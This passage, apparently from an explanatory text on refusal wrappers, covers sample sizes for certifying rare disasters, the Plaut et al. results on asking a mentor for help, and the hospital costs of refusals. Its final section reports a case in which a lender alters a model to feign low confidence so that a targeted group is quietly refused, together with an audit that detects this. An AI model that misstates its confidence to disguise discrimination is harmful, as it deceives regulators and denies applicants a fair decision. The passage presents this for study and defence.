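| Error rate per use | 1,000 uses | 100,000 uses | 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any disaster over a million uses at 1%, the error rate per use must be about one in 100 million. Certifying that takes about 300 million error-free cases, or 300 for every planned use.

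Giving disasters a higher loss doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1, a disaster has a loss of one million, and the average loss must be at most 0.05. Conformal risk control averages the calibration losses together with one worst-case loss, so it can't certify any threshold with fewer than about 20 million calibration cases, even if all their losses are zero.

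Testing where disasters are likely can help much more. Suppose all disasters come from one known type of case, which makes up one in 10,000 inputs. If the error rate for that type is at most 1%, disasters occur on at most one in a million inputs. Certifying that 1% limit takes only 299 error-free cases of that type, instead of three million random ones. The wrapper could also refuse every case of that type with almost no loss of coverage. Both approaches fail if disasters also come from cases that nobody thought to test, and protecting against those with random testing still takes the full three million cases.

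### Errors that can't be undone

Under an average guarantee, successes can make up for errors made at other times. After a long good record, SafePredict can therefore release hundreds of wrong predictions in a row. Even D-Prod's constant cap on excess errors is too loose if a single error is fatal.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply probabilities instead of adding losses. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. A round with a 50% risk halves this chance, and later rounds cannot raise it again.

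The learner, or agent, can ask for help from a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system. The mentor shows what they would do, and that action is carried out. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus its own. The goal is for both this regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer.

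The main assumption, called *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. Formally, using the mentor's action from an input at distance r changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lr, for some constant L. If L = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the added risk is at most one in 1,000.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor shrinks toward zero, the agent's regret can approach 1, the worst possible value. They split the inputs between 0 and 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from the mentor's answer in one.

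Suppose there are 10,000 sections and L = 1. The wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly avoid it.

Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. The class can have a finite VC dimension, provided that the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. Against an adversary who picks each input exactly, it must instead have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement. The algorithm for two actions combines two parts:

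1. It uses Hedge, a form of exponential weighting, to choose among the candidate policies. It asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds and updates the weights only then.
2. Before following the chosen policy, it looks for a similar input on which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor.

The first part limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the second limits the risk of each departure.

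Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe an input. The table shows these two powers for a million rounds, without the constants and logarithmic factors.

| Features n | Added chance of catastrophe | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
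| 2 | 6% | 250,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

The full bounds are higher. The factor log T is about 14 for a million rounds, so even with one feature, the bound on questions exceeds the number of rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a useful limit for a system of realistic size. It also only compares the agent with the mentor, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe where the mentor would cause one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system.

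Users want agents to earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, but an earlier paper on avoiding catastrophe left open whether an agent can do both when its actions have lasting effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) conclude that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They give the example of two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which.

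Some earlier definitions of regret miss this difficulty because they compare the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent reaches. After the wrong choice, all actions are equally bad, so the agent counts as doing as well as possible. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with the mentor when both start from the same point and each follows its own path. They prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. Two earlier results with a mentor covered only finitely many situations.

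The average regret again falls slowly when there are many features. With n features, the regret after T steps is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). With ten features, halving the average takes about four million times as many steps.

### When the default isn't safe

A doctor who takes over a refused case may be slow, tired or wrong. Suppose a base predictor gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A wrapper refuses 200 cases, including 40 of the 50 errors, and passes them to doctors. These cases are harder than average, and the doctors get 20 of them wrong, so the refusals reduce the total number of errors by 20. If the delay from each refusal does more than a tenth as much harm as an error, releasing every prediction would do less harm. If overwork raises the doctors' error rate on these cases from 10% to 20%, the refusals don't reduce the total number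 of errors.

The harm from a refusal can also depend on the number of other refusals. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day and clinicians can review 220 refused cases a day. A wrapper that refuses 200 a day causes no backlog. If the user lowers ε and refusals rise to 250, a backlog grows by 30 cases a day. After 50 working days, 1,500 patients are waiting, and a new patient's case takes almost seven days to reach a clinician. Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty c for each refusal, but once the clinicians are at capacity, each further refusal also delays every case behind it.

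This problem arises when a hospital cuts staff because it expects the wrapper to handle most cases. If it plans for 60% coverage and the wrapper then refuses everything, for example because the predictor has failed, the remaining staff face 2.5 times the planned number of cases. The hospital could keep enough staff in reserve, but that would reduce the savings that justified the wrapper. The problem doesn't arise if the default is existing practice and the staff stay in place, as in the German screening programme.

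The figures in these examples are invented. A hospital would have to measure its own delays and its clinicians' error rates on refused cases to find the break-even point, because a certificate for released predictions doesn't include them. Refusals may also burden some groups more than others. Jones and colleagues studied only the accuracy of released predictions, and left the harms of refusing and the fairness of unequal refusal rates to future work.

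### Refusal as a pretext

Refusals can also be deliberate. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender alters its model to report low confidence for those people, so the wrapper refuses to decide their cases. It then sends them through a long review or asks for more documents until many give up. Regulators see few rejections and a system that seems cautious.

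An error guarantee doesn't prevent this, because refusing more cases cannot raise the joint error. Checking the model's accuracy doesn't reveal it either, since the altered model still predicts the right label about as often as before. The table shows three of the five tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

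| Task | Targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married, in a professional job | 8% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 23% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 |

The proposed check therefore measures calibration. If a model is right in 94% of a group's cases but reports only 60% confidence, the gap is 34 percentage points. If that group makes up 2% of all cases, it adds only about 0.7 points to the average gap, so the check sorts cases into bins by confidence and tests the gap in each bin.

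The lender may not want to show its model to an auditor, so Rabanser and colleagues use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to one model, so it can't swap in another later. It then proves to the auditor that it ran this model correctly on a reference set of labelled cases, and that the gap in every bin is below a public limit.

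The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, so a reference set of 1,000 people would take about seven minutes. For the much larger photograph model, the estimate is 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case, so a reference set of the same size would take almost four days.

Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of intent, because models are often badly calibrated by accident. A passed check is also inconclusive if the reference set contains few people from the targeted group. In their tests, detection became less reliable as they removed more of these people from the set. The auditor therefore needs some idea of whom the lender might target, just as a group guarantee requires the user to name the groups. The reference set also needs true outcomes, and nobody can observe whether an applicant who never got a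 loan would have repaid it.
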